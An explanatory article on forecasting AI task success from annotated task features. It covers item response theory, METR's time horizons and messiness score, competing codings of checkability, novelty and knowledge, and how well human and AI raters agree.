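# Predicting AI Task Success from Annotated Task Features

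## What is being predicted, and from what?

Reports on AI systems usually give the share of tasks a system completes on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of test tasks. A smaller line of research tries to predict which tasks a system will complete. Researchers record properties of many tasks before looking at how any AI system did on them, then fit a statistical model that uses those properties to estimate the probability of success. Each property, recorded as a number or a yes/no label, is called a task feature. Examples are how long the task takes a skilled person, how easily someone can check an answer, how much specialist knowledge the work requires, and how unusual the problem is. The statistical methods come from educational testing and are about half a century old, but most studies that apply them to present-day AI date from 2025 and 2026.

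### The dispute over uneven performance

AI systems can now complete some software projects that would take a person months, yet they fail at far shorter tasks of other kinds. People have proposed several explanations. The tasks that AI does well may be easy to check, resemble what the developer trained it on, require no new ideas, or lack the unclear goals, scattered information and changing surroundings that make real work messy.

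Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a testable claim that AI systems are strongest at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and inexpensive to verify and need little novel ideation. Greenblatt measured this advantage with a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human when an AI system should succeed on half of tasks of that length. For models publicly available in March 2026, Greenblatt estimated a horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. That is about 20 times the horizon on the task suite of METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Greenblatt had earlier expected a gap of about 4 times.

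In the proposed mechanism, the AI system writes tests, runs its work against them, fixes what fails and repeats, so a bad decision takes some time to fix but seldom ruins the project. This relies on checkability, meaning how easily someone can tell whether a proposed answer is right or wrong. Checkability matters to the AI during the task, and also to the developer during training, because reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts) works best where a program can tell success from failure. Greenblatt thinks performance drops more when the AI can no longer check its own work, and then drops by a smaller amount when the developer cannot readily check it either. The developer's side of the argument is called verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that checking an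 answer can be harder than proposing one. For example, anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it works would take years.

The grader that scores the finished work is another checker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a measured time horizon of about an hour on tasks that a program scored, yet a randomised trial by METR found that AI tools slowed software developers down on work that included many hour-long tasks. To explain this discrepancy, METR (2025) hypothesised that AI systems are much better at work a program can score than at the rest of what developers ask of them.

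A broader version of the claim is that AI performs better on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two, and cite their own trial, in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. METR's capability update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has similar findings. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that depend on judgement. When models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

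Such contrasts are hard to interpret because a research paper differs from a well-specified coding task in nearly every respect at once. It is harder to check, needs more new ideas, has a vaguer goal and gives the developer less to train on. Another possible explanation, which the usual list omits, is that a large coding project with tests is easy to split into small pieces, each of which a worker could complete with little knowledge of the whole. This may be why AI copes with the project's length.

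Greenblatt's own trials offer a slightly cleaner comparison. On two very large software projects, each roughly 3 to 30 person-years in size, an AI system working almost alone did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research problem that could also be checked easily and with few resources, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because its ideas were weak and it chose poorly among them. Ease of checking was evidently not enough for it to do well there. But the problem also started from a solution that people had already optimised well, which may also have limited progress, and three tasks judged by the person who ran them are weak evidence. Choosing among the explanations requires many tasks that combine the properties in different ways, and a method for tallying the results.

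### Outcomes on one side, features on the other

An invented example with four tasks and three AI systems shows the form of the data. A 1 marks success and a 0 failure.

| Task | Human time | AI can test its work | Needs a new idea | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a function that fails a test | 16 min | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Port a small library to another language | 256 min | yes | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
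| Choose the most promising of five experiments | 16 min | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed up an already fast algorithm | 256 min | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for the three systems form a table of systems by tasks, which researchers fill in by running the systems. The columns for human time, testing and new ideas form a second table, of tasks by features. Researchers fill in this one by measuring the features or by giving annotators a rubric, a set of written instructions for choosing each rating.

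In real data a cell is sometimes a fraction, because a system may succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Ten runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of ten tasks, and the number of different tasks limits what a study of features can find.

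### From a table to a probability

The standard tool for a yes/no outcome is logistic regression:

P(success) = sigmoid(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the features of a task. The fitting procedure chooses the starting value a and the weights b that make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds of success, which the sigmoid converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 1.2 to 77%, and −1.2 to 23%. A weight of 0.5 on whether an AI can test a task means that a task it can test has log-odds 0.5 higher than an otherwise identical task it cannot.

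The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised for school tests, does without features:

P(success) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

Each system has one ability and each task one difficulty, both estimated only from the table of successes and failures. This is the simplest model in item response theory (IRT), a family of models that jointly estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items. The log-odds of success are the ability minus the difficulty, so a system of ability 0.5 has log-odds of −1.2, or a 23% chance of success, on a task of difficulty 1.7. Predictions depend only on this difference, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them.

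METR's time-horizon formula puts a measured quantity where the Rasch model has an estimated difficulty:

P(success) = sigmoid(α − β · log₂(human time))

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it, typically out of about four who tried. For the 29% of tasks where METR had no usable measurement, the human time is an expert's estimate. For a system with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, a task of 256 minutes (eight doublings of one minute) gives 3.6 − 0.6 × 8 = −1.2, which is a 23% predicted chance of success. A task of 16 minutes (four doublings) gives 3.6 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, or 77%. The system's time horizon is 64 minutes (six doublings), where the two terms cancel and the predicted chance is 50%.

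The fitted numbers depend somewhat on the fitting method, and more so now that the best systems complete most of the tasks in the suite. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted weights small, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

METR at first fitted a separate β for each system. If all systems share one β, the formula becomes a Rasch model in which human time alone determines a task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that the shared version predicted tasks outside the fitting data better on eleven of their twelve measures. They then let difficulty follow a curve instead of a straight line in the logarithm of human time. The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so human time is of little use for predicting success.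 Nguyen and Fithian also cite earlier work in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time therefore leaves some of the variation in difficulty for other features to explain, and perhaps a lot of it outside software.

### Difficulty as a weighted sum

A Rasch difficulty exists only for tasks that some system has already attempted, and it gives no reason why one task is harder than another. The step that defines this whole field is to write difficulty itself as a weighted sum of features:

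difficulty = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The psychologist Gerhard Fischer published this idea in 1973 as the linear logistic test model and applied it to calculus exercises. The features recorded which rules of differentiation an exercise required, and the weights measured how much each rule added to its difficulty. A teacher could use the weights to work out how hard a new exercise would be before any pupil had seen it.

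The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose the invented system has an ability of 3.6, and a task's difficulty rises by 0.5 with each doubling of human time, by 0.9 if the AI has no means of testing its work, and by 0.7 if the task needs a new idea (with c = 0). A 256-minute task that the AI can test and that known methods will solve has a difficulty of 4.0, which gives the AI a 40% chance of success. Without the means of testing, the difficulty is 4.9 and the chance is 21%. If the task also needs a new idea, the difficulty is 5.6 and the chance is 12%. METR's formula with a shared β is a linear logistic test model with a single feature, the logarithm of human time. The dispute over uneven performance is about which other features deserve a weight and how large those weights are.

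Fischer's model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that tasks with identical labels are exactly equally hard, which real tasks never are. Later versions, called explanatory IRT, relax this by adding a random term for each task to capture the difficulty its labels miss. Nguyen and Fithian include this term and add another for each family of related tasks. The second assumption is that the weights add up, so having no tests lowers an AI's log-odds of success by the same amount on a ten-minute task as on a ten-day one.

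*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022), an early study of AI, shows what feature coding can do and where simply adding up the effects of features works poorly. It used results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019, in which software agents moved about a simulated three-dimensional arena and took tests inspired by research on animal cognition. The study covered 68 agents and 99 of the simplest tasks, where the agent only had to reach a reward in the open. Theory suggested that success should depend on the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind, but not on its colour or whether it was to the left or right. The coding required no judgement because the competition's own files contained the values.

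The correlations with success, on a scale from −1 to 1, were −0.20 for distance, −0.19 for lying behind the agent, −0.13 for small size, −0.08 for colour and 0.02 for left or right position. They are weak but in the expected order.

The features were more informative for individual agents. Two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates overall. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes were largely unpredictable from size and distance. Sparklemotion was fairly good at reaching rewards on its left but not those on its right, although in theory the side should not matter. To predict where a third agent, y.yang, would succeed, Burnell and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a branching series of questions about size, distance and position. y.yang's success fell steadily with distance when rewards were large, but distance made no clear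 difference when they were small. A weighted sum misses this pattern unless the analyst adds a separate term for the combination of size and distance. The tasks also covered the features unevenly. Most rewards lay 20 to 35 units away and none lay 5 to 10 or 45 to 50 units away, so any prediction for those two ranges is a guess based on results at nearby distances.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), a later paper on the same competition, went back to a logistic curve and measured navigation ability in the same unit as the feature. An agent with an ability of 20 metres does very well at much shorter distances, performs at chance around 20 metres and fails at much longer distances. METR's horizon similarly expresses an AI system's ability in minutes of human work.

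### What "controlling for" means

Suppose one AI system attempts 200 invented tasks, which differ in whether the AI can check its own work and whether they need a new idea.

| | No new idea needed | New idea needed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can check its work | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| AI cannot check its work | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

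When the need for a new idea is held fixed, the AI's success rate is 10 percentage points higher on tasks it can check than on tasks it cannot. Among tasks that need no new idea, it succeeds on 80% of those it can check and 70% of those it cannot. Among tasks that need one, the figures are 40% and 30%. The gap in the totals is 34 points (72% against 38%), mostly because most of the checkable tasks need no new idea and most of the others do. The success rate is 40 points lower on tasks that need a new idea, whether or not the AI can check them.

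Comparing tasks within columns in this way is called "controlling for" a feature. A feature's independent weight is the strength of its link with success when the other measured features are held fixed. A logistic regression estimates this weight without sorting tasks into cells, which is useful because ten yes/no features would create 1,024 cells. Fitted to the 200 tasks with checkability as the only feature, the regression would give checkability a weight of about 1.4 in log-odds. With both features included, that weight would drop to about 0.5.

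The Animal-AI figures show the same shrinkage. Rewards behind the agent also tended to be far away, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two features. The published correlations imply that distance's correlation with success shrinks from −0.20 to about −0.10 when position is held fixed, and position's shrinks from −0.19 to about −0.08 when distance is held fixed. If every distant reward had been behind the agent and every near one in front, the two features' contributions could not have been separated. This procedure can also adjust only for recorded features. If the checkable tasks in the table were also the ones most like the system's training data, the remaining 10 points might be due to familiarity.

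### Prediction, description and cause

Someone who only wants to predict success can use any information that works, even if it doesn't explain the result. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues for treating such prediction as a research field, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys safely. A logistic formula with one feature, how winding the road is, predicts one car's failures well. A similar formula using fog works for another car, two more cars need both features, and simple formulas of this kind don't work well for the last two. A passenger deciding whether to set out doesn't need to know why fog is correlated with failure. A predictor doesn't have to use features of the task at all. The same paper suggests looking at whether more powerful systems fail on similar tasks, which may predict a weaker system's results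 very well without explaining why either system fails.

Describing which features go with success differs from forecasting success, because the weights matter more than the accuracy of the forecast. Two models can predict equally well while one gives nearly all the weight to checkability and the other gives it to familiarity. A forecaster could use either model as long as new tasks resemble the old ones, but the two models support opposite sides of the dispute.

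If Greenblatt is right that a loop of writing tests and repairing failures helps AI systems succeed, taking the tests away from a system should make it fail at tasks it would otherwise have completed, and supplying good tests for a task that lacked them should help. A positive independent weight on checkability would fit this explanation, but it would also appear if developers had trained their systems mainly on checkable tasks and the tests did nothing during the work. The direct way to distinguish these explanations is to give the same system the same task with and without the means to check its work.

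## How are checkability, novelty and required knowledge turned into numbers?

Checkability, novelty and required knowledge have no natural unit, unlike human time, which is measured in minutes. Every study that uses them therefore needs its own definitions, and a person or an AI model to apply them. Two studies can both report a weight for checkability even though they measured different properties of the same tasks.

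### Yes/no labels, ordered scales and sums

The simplest format is a checklist of yes/no labels. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, to record 16 complications of real-world work. They applied it to 97 software tasks from the HCAST collection, which take people between a minute and 30 hours, and to the seven eight-hour machine-learning problems of RE-Bench. A yes/no label doesn't record how much of a property a task has, so it needs a cut-off, which can require fine judgement. For the label on irreversible mistakes, annotators had to imagine a person at the 20th percentile of those with the right background and judge whether that person had more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their achievable score in the first half of their working time.

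Ordered scales keep more information. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, with a description and example tasks for each level from 0 to 5+. On the scale for knowledge of the formal sciences, which include mathematics and computer science, level 3 covers what people typically learn in high school, such as what an algorithm is; level 4 covers undergraduate material, such as the principles of object-oriented programming; and level 5+ covers graduate material, such as homological algebra.

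Putting such a level into a weighted sum assumes that every step adds the same difficulty, whether from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 5. Zhou and colleagues tried to space the levels evenly. By their rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. They took the rule from statistics on education, and it suits knowledge better than novelty. One of their level 3 examples for novelty is the sum of a 16-digit and a 17-digit number. Hardly any text contains that sum, but far more than one person in 100 can work it out. A decision tree avoids the problem because it only splits tasks above and below some level, so the levels have to be in the right order but not evenly spaced.

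METR's messiness score is a sum: it counts how many of the 16 labels apply. In a regression, this is the same as including all 16 labels and forcing them to share one weight:

w · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) = w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·x₁₆

Having no way to check an answer then counts as much as coming from a real-life problem. Two tasks with a score of 3 get the same prediction even if they have no complication in common. In return, the analyst has to estimate only one weight instead of 16, which helps with about a hundred tasks. Labels can also overlap, so that one complication adds two points. For example, a task that allows only a few queries to a program that verifies answers counts as resource-limited, and it may also count as hard to reset because the AI cannot get its queries back.

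Labels can also be combined by a logical rule. In a 2026 analysis of METR's tasks, GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 factors, most of them yes/no. One combined label represents Greenblatt's claim about where AI is strongest. It is 1 only if the AI can check at least a good proxy for its score with little effort, the task needs no novel ideas, and the work is purely software engineering. A task that meets two of these conditions gets 0, the same as a task that meets none, whereas a sum would give it partial credit. The rule therefore suits a claim that the conditions matter in combination.

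### Different measurements of checkability

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which tasks coding agents will complete. They had an AI model grade each task on 15 features, including how easy it is to verify that the task was done correctly. The table shows this feature alongside the codings that METR and the 2026 analysis used.

| Coding | Who checks | When it applies |
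|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues: no provided verification mechanisms | The AI during the task | The task offers no way to check the answer or score midway, and checking takes non-trivial work |
| Kwa and colleagues: not purely automatic scoring | The grader afterwards | A program alone cannot settle the score or enforce all the rules |
| Ge and colleagues: ease of verification | Anyone confirming that the work is correct | A graded rating |
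| 2026 analysis: exact score tool | The AI during the task | A supplied tool or script shows the exact score, without limit |
| 2026 analysis: exact score | The AI during the task | As above, or the AI can reproduce the scoring itself |
| 2026 analysis: reasonable proxy | The AI during the task | The AI can get a number that tracks its score well |
| 2026 analysis: known threshold | The AI during the task | The AI can reliably tell whether its solution passes |
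| 2026 analysis: guessed threshold | The AI during the task | The AI can reliably tell how well it is doing, even without knowing the pass mark |

Codings can disagree even about the same checker. Suppose a task lets the AI query a verifier three times. The task has a means of verification under METR's first label, but it doesn't qualify for the 2026 labels for an exact score or a reasonable proxy, because both require unlimited checks. A single pass/fail test that the AI can run freely satisfies the label for a known threshold but not the one for a reasonable proxy. This difference matters for the dispute over why checking helps, because the AI can learn when to stop from a pass/fail test, but with a score that rises in small steps it can also see whether each change was an improvement.

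None of these codings separately measures whether the developer can check answers during training. METR's label for scoring comes closest, since a program that grades a task could also reward a model for completing it. But Kwa and colleagues describe all their tasks as automatically scored, so the label can only identify partial exceptions, such as a ban on reverse engineering that no program enforces.

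Zhou and colleagues' demand scales have no dimension for checkability. Their 18 rubrics cover attention, language, learning, metacognition, social understanding, several kinds of reasoning, five areas of knowledge, novelty, and the time the work takes. The closest rubric rates how well a solver must recognise the limits of its own knowledge, not whether the task provides feedback. A separate nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong. Zhou and colleagues included only tasks with an objective answer that an AI grader could verify automatically, so a rubric for checkability by the grader would have shown little variation in their data.

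### Novelty, familiarity and knowledge

METR's label "novel situation" applies when a task has an unusual constraint or property that is a significant source of its difficulty. An odd but easy task does not qualify, so the definition already contains some of what the feature is supposed to predict. Zhou and colleagues' atypicality scale rates how unlikely a task is to appear on the internet or in textbooks and tests, regardless of its difficulty. It runs from "What is 2 + 2?" at level 0 to designing 20 Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations at level 5+.

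The 2026 analysis has separate labels for whether a task resembles what developers train frontier models on, whether known approaches are enough to solve it, and whether it needs new ideas. These labels can differ for the same task. In the long addition example, the exact problem is rare, but the method is familiar and requires no new ideas. Raters also lack direct evidence of how familiar a task is. GPT-4o rated atypicality using only the rubric and the text of the task, so its ratings are guesses about what other texts contain.

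Zhou and colleagues measure required knowledge by level of human education, and Ge and colleagues rate how much domain-specific knowledge a task needs. The 2026 analysis counts a task as far from the training data if it needs unusual skills or domain knowledge that the data does not cover well, and has no separate label for required knowledge. Graduate-level chemistry could therefore have a very high knowledge demand in Zhou and colleagues' scheme but count as familiar in the 2026 analysis, if AI systems have trained on plenty of it. METR's checklist has a label for information seeking, but this concerns facts the AI could not know in advance, such as how an unfamiliar system behaves.

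### One bug under several schemes

Suppose a user reports that a Python library crashes on certain dates. An AI system is given the report and the library's code and has to fix the bug. A program then scores the fix with tests the AI never sees. SWE-bench Verified, one of the four benchmarks Ge and colleagues studied, consists of real software issues in roughly this format. The definitions give this task the following codes.

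| Coding | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR: no provided verification mechanisms | Yes | The AI has to write its own tests |
| METR: not purely automatic scoring | No | A program runs the hidden tests |
| Ge and colleagues: ease of verification | Probably easy | Tests for the fix already exist |
| 2026 analysis: exact score tool, exact score | No | The AI cannot run or reproduce the hidden tests |
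| 2026 analysis: reasonable proxy | Yes | The AI can write several tests and count how many pass |
| 2026 analysis: known threshold, guessed threshold | Probably no | The hidden tests may cover behaviour missing from the report |
| METR: novel situation | No | Nothing about the task is unusual |
| Zhou and colleagues: atypicality | About 3 | Bug fixes are common, but this bug is rare |
| 2026 analysis: close to training distribution | Yes | The definition gives debugging as an example |
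| Zhou and colleagues: formal-science knowledge | About 4 | Object-oriented programming is a level 4 example |

The bug is checkable for the grader and, by the proxy label, for the AI, but METR's label makes it uncheckable for the AI. Some of the codes are debatable. If one line copied from the report reproduces the crash, checking the fix takes hardly any work, and an annotator could reasonably drop METR's label. But a fix that passes this check can still fail because, as Ge and colleagues point out, the tests in these benchmarks often cover properties missing from the problem statement.

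The choice of label could reverse a result. If AI did better on bug fixes like this one than on the other tasks in a study, the same successes and failures would make checkability appear to help under the proxy label and to hurt under METR's.

### What the rater sees

Two contractors and one researcher produced METR's labels. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, which received one rubric and one task at a time and reasoned step by step before choosing a level. With 16,108 tasks and 18 rubrics, this produced 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 tasks on one rubric, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours for the whole set.

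A rater who only reads a task description may not learn whether a scoring tool exists, or whether the tool shows the AI its score. For the 2026 analysis, GPT-5.4 therefore rated each task from inside the task's environment, with the same tools as an AI attempting the task. It could run commands and read any scoring code it found.

Ge and colleagues based their features on the problem statement, the state of the code, the tests and the reference solution, a fix known to work. A reference solution reveals much about how hard the task turned out to be. A rater who sees a 400-line fix spread over nine files might raise the rating for required knowledge and lower the one for ease of verification, although neither follows from the length of the fix. A regression would then attribute to knowledge and checkability an effect that is due to the size of the solution. This does little harm in forecasting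 but is a serious problem in explaining failures. Withholding the solution also has a drawback. GPT-5.4 was not given it, and the analyst later thought it might have helped in judging how much novel thinking a task required.

Knowledge of AI's weaknesses can influence the features more directly. The 2026 prompt also asked GPT-5.4 to rate, from −10 to 10, how much harder each task is for AI than for humans. GPT-5.4 had to give this rating in the same answer as the other labels and then recheck the whole answer. This could skew the other labels to fit the model's prediction of where AI tends to fail.

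A vague impression of a task's difficulty can predict success fairly well. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the version of the study published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. They measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing). On tasks like those used for fitting, the difficulty rating alone averaged 0.73, against 0.84 for the full set of demand ratings. Ratings of several features could therefore still be fairly predictive even if they all reflected only a general impression of difficulty.

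GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models whose success the ratings were used to predict. To check whether this mattered, Zhou and colleagues correlated the differences between its ratings and human ratings with its failures on the same questions. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, which they read as little or no association. The average is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the individual values run from −0.35 to 0.38, and positive and negative ones partly cancel. With 50 tasks per scale, chance alone would rarely produce values beyond about ±0.28, and five of the 18 are outside that range.

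Knowledge of outcomes can also influence which features are chosen, before anyone rates a task. For the messiness score, METR's staff chose complications they expected to affect AI performance and make tasks harder. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this partly selects for factors that the models of the time struggled with. This selection may exaggerate the link between messiness and failure, and make the score less useful for much earlier or later models.

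### How well raters agree

To compare GPT-4o's ratings with a human consensus, Zhou and colleagues took 50 tasks for each of their 18 scales, with at least three at every level. Five of the paper's authors rated the tasks, with three rating each one. They met to discuss every task on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote.

The measure of agreement, r_WG, compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have:

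r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance of random ratings)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually consider values above 0.7 good. The table shows the scales for novelty and knowledge, and includes two more AI raters that the 2026 version added.

| Scale | Humans before discussion | GPT-4o and consensus | DeepSeek-V3 and consensus | Llama 3.1 8B and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
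| Atypicality | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Formal sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Applied sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Average of all 18 scales | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

By this measure, GPT-4o's ratings agree with the consensus about as closely as the humans' ratings agreed with one another. Its ratings are also fairly consistent. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, the agreement between its new and old ratings was 0.92. Some disagreements with the humans are large, though. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the humans settled on level 0 for applied-science knowledge and GPT-4o's rating was level 4, perhaps because the border between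 biology and medicine is unclear. The human raters attributed the differences among themselves to misread terms, gaps in their knowledge, cultural background and probably tiredness. They had also worked on the study, so outsiders with only the rubrics might agree less.

The figures are less impressive than they sound, because r_WG is a lenient measure for this purpose. On a six-level scale, two raters who are one level apart on every task score about 0.83, even if one gives every task a 3 while the other alternates between 2 and 4, so that their ratings are unrelated. A rank correlation would be a better measure, because a regression depends on which tasks get higher ratings than others. The main text of the 2025 preprint describes the figures for GPT-4o as rank correlations, but its methods section and the 2026 supplement both describe them as r_WG.

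Kwa and colleagues report no agreement figure for METR's 16 labels. They did measure agreement on the quality of proposed code changes. Scores from people who maintained the code correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, while contractors' scores correlated at 0.5 to 0.6, which suggests that familiarity with the work makes ratings more consistent. The 2026 analysis has no agreement figure either. Its author checked some of GPT-5.4's labels by hand and found them reasonable, but some definitions were vague and the author did not always know a task well enough to be confident.

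## What did METR find when it scored tasks for messiness?

When METR's researchers read records of AI systems attempting tasks, they noticed that the systems struggled most when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. Two of the hardest tasks for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", required the AI to work out a hidden function when every probe was costly. METR already knew that AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. It wanted to know whether messiness lowered success further, and whether AI was improving more slowly on messy tasks. The results appeared in March 2025 in the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR kept them when it revised the paper.

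### The tasks and their scores

The 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46 families of similar tasks and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One of the shortest is to look up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person a minute. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster. The seven RE-Bench problems involve research engineering, such as repairing a language model after someone has scrambled the table it uses to represent words.

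The 16 complications on METR's checklist fall into four rough groups (the grouping is not METR's).

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Unclear goals or feedback | No provided way to check the answer; scoring not purely automatic; scoring not fully described; unstated requirements that still count; effects that are hard to trace to the AI's own actions |
| Costly mistakes | A limited resource; a starting state that is hard to restore; irreversible mistakes |
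| Active surroundings | An environment that changes by itself; real-time coordination; opponents that exploit weaknesses |
| Realistic or unusual work | A real-life source; a novel situation; a need to seek information; a need for the AI to modify itself; a need for the AI to improve itself |

Kwa and colleagues illustrate unstated requirements with a request for a small, accurate language model. A model that takes a minute to produce each word fragment could meet every written condition and still be useless. Effects are hard to trace when, for instance, an AI is tuning a network of computers that sometimes slows down for reasons the instructions don't mention, because the AI can't tell whether its own changes caused a slowdown.

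The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Several of the complications hardly occur in these tasks. A program scores every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, few HCAST tasks depend on a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. The environment also seldom changes unless the AI acts. Most of the variation in messiness scores must therefore come from the other factors, and the results contain little information about real-time coordination, for example.

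People also disagree about what counts as messy. Filan interviewed David Rein, a co-author of the paper, in *47 – David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast episode recorded in September 2025. Rein said that a colleague at METR would call none of the tasks messy, partly because programs score them and partly because the instructions tell the AI what to do. Rein added that much of the difficulty in real work is finding out what to do.

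### The regression

METR first predicted success from length alone, using the curve it had fitted to each AI system's results. It then subtracted the prediction from what had actually happened:

excess success rate = observed success rate − success rate predicted from human time

If the curve predicts success on 50% of attempts at a task and the observed rate is 35%, the excess success rate is −15 percentage points. A negative value means that the task is harder for AI than its length suggests. Finally, METR fitted a straight line to the excess success rates and messiness scores of the HCAST tasks:

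excess success rate = constant − 0.081 × messiness score

Each additional complication is associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, averaged across the AI systems. A task with a score of 6 has 2.8 more complications than the average task, so its expected success rate is about 23 points lower (2.8 × 8.1) if both tasks take people equally long.

In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take humans 59 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks that take them about 15 minutes. On the same curve, its chance drops from 50% to 27% when a task becomes about two and a half times as long. For this model, raising the messiness score of an hour-long task from 3.2 to 6 would thus reduce its chance of success about as much as lengthening the task to two and a half hours.

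The messiness score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success (R² = 0.251), the part of success that task length doesn't predict. Over METR's whole suite, length, measured in human time, accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in average success. If that were also true of HCAST, messiness would account for a quarter of the remaining 20%, or 5% of the total. The real share is probably larger, because the whole suite includes 66 tasks that take people only seconds and that nearly every system completes. These tasks make length a better predictor than it would be among longer tasks alone.

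Kwa and colleagues give no margin of error for the slope. A standard calculation from the published R², treating the 97 tasks as independent, gives a range of about −0.05 to −0.11. But tasks in the same family resemble each other, and counting each of the 46 families as a single observation widens the range to between −0.04 and −0.12. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the link, but the true effect could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the published figure.

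Kwa and colleagues say that the straight line is only a rough description. For example, a predicted success rate of 5% cannot drop by 23 points. The line also fails for work much messier than METR's tasks. For writing a research paper, it would predict a success rate 47 to 96 points below that of an average task of the same length, which for most long tasks would be negative. The regression gives good reason to expect AI to do worse on such work than its time horizon suggests, but it can't be used to estimate how much worse.

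### What else could explain the link

Besides messiness, the regression accounts only for task length. Messier tasks might also need rarer knowledge, require more new ideas, or be less like AI training data. Any of these could lower success and give messiness a negative slope even if the complications themselves did no harm. METR's "novel situation" label partly captures these differences, but the regression has no separate terms for knowledge or familiarity.

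The control for length is also imperfect. Messier tasks tend to be longer, and METR's procedure attributes any effect the two features share to length, which makes the slope for messiness too shallow. But human times are imprecise, so the procedure may not remove the full effect of length, and the remainder could make the slope too steep.

Because the score is a sum, the regression cannot show which complications matter. In the two tasks with a hidden function, for example, the AI has to seek information, its probes are limited or carry a penalty, and it has no easy way to check its answer. If tasks like these produced much of the slope, any of the three complications could be responsible, or only their combination. The same slope could also arise if only three or four of the 16 factors hurt performance, but hurt it greatly.

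METR's reading of the records suggests that missing feedback is one of the factors that hurt performance. Every model it examined often had trouble determining whether its solution was right when there were no tests or script to check answers. METR's staff sorted 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and attributed half to giving up too early, a category that includes submitting an answer without checking it. They attributed 8 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4 to the same cause. But o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did, so the two sets of failures are not directly comparable. People who look through failures for a cause are also likely to find the one they expect.

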